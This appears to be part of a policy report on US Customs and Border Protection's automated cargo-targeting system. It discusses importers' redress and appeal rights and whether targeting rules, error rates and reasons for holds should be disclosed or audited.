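Since 2007, travellers who are repeatedly delayed or refused boarding have been able to apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. The department reviews its records and issues a redress number, which travellers can add to future bookings so that screeners can tell them apart from people with similar names. The department often does not tell applicants whether they were on a watch list.

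The programme is designed for travellers, not for companies whose goods CBP keeps stopping. CBP could offer importers something similar by linking each match that officers have ruled out to a verified company number. It would need to review these clearances when a company changed owners or new intelligence arrived.

### The right to appeal

Article 4 of the Trade Facilitation Agreement gives anyone who receives an administrative decision from customs the right to an appeal or review. The reviewer can be a court, a higher authority, or an authority independent of the office that made the decision. Customs must also give reasons, so that the person can decide whether and how to appeal. Article 5 requires customs to tell the carrier or importer promptly when it detains declared goods for inspection.

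The agreement defines an administrative decision as one with a legal effect on the rights and obligations of a specific person. A refusal to admit goods clearly qualifies and a temporary hold might, but a risk score alone probably does not. Only governments can bring a case under the agreement at the World Trade Organization, so an importer has to rely on appeals under national law.

Appeals against the software itself are rarer. New America found that none of the AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory offered a way to contest a result. But the department left the questions about appeals and other safeguards unanswered in 90% of cases, so some procedures may have existed without being listed.

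### Should the rules stay secret?

Smugglers who knew the rules could change their shipments to avoid triggering them. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if releasing them could help people evade the law. Replacing an exposed rule also takes time, and the score is less useful until the rule is replaced.

But some rules would still work if CBP disclosed them. If importers know that a missing address adds points, most will supply the address, as the law already requires. A smuggler may supply a false one, but officers can check it. If a rule is based on intelligence about a particular smuggling group, however, the group could change its methods as soon as it learned of the rule. CBP could publish the rules that people can avoid only by complying with the law, and keep the rest secret. GAO's reports already mention some of the rules that CBP could publish,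 including the points for missing addresses.

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes that the agency cannot. An importer may know that its manufacturer is not the firm on the watch list, but it cannot point this out unless it knows about the match. Secrecy can also hide poor work, as when CBP launched a set of scoring weights without testing their accuracy. Both arguments support giving more information to auditors, the public and affected importers, though each group needs different details.

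#### Confidential audit

Auditors can examine the rules without publishing them. The 2012 notice allows the department to share ATS records with auditors, and with courts and opposing parties during a lawsuit. In 2010, the department cited oversight by its inspector general and by Congress as a safeguard.

In a 2023 letter, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee asked CBP whether independent third parties audited the AI it used in trade. Audits are too infrequent, however, to help an importer whose container is stuck in port. A reviewer with security clearance but no role in targeting could handle individual complaints. The reviewer could look at the match, order a correction and tell the importer that the problem was solved, without revealing the targeting rule.

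#### Published error rates

A smuggler cannot learn what triggers a hold from a national error rate. In 2012, GAO published CBP's true and false positive rates in a report that left out sensitive information, which suggests the government did not consider the rates dangerous to disclose. Rates for individual ports or products would be riskier to publish, because they could show where the controls were weakest.

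CBP could also publish how many holds it places, how long they last and how many result from false name matches. Szakonyi reports that the government does not disclose how often it holds shipments, although many traders say that holds increased sharply after a presidential order in June 2026. CBP responded that its decisions are based on "risk-based targeting and intelligence, not arbitrary enforcement", but outsiders cannot check either claim without figures.

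#### Reasons given after release

Customs rules already keep some information secret only temporarily. Until the goods reach the port, officers may not tell an importer which packages they will examine. A formal detention notice must also state a specific reason. CBP could do the same for shorter holds by sending a brief explanation after release, such as "incomplete data", "random inspection" or "possible name match, now resolved".

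A company that compared the reasons given for many shipments might still work out some of the rules. CBP could reduce this risk by using broad categories, delaying the explanation and giving none during an investigation. It should mention a name match only after officers have ruled it out, to avoid alerting a company that really is on the list. Even with these limits, the importer of the chairs would know to include the manufacturer's identification number in its next filing.
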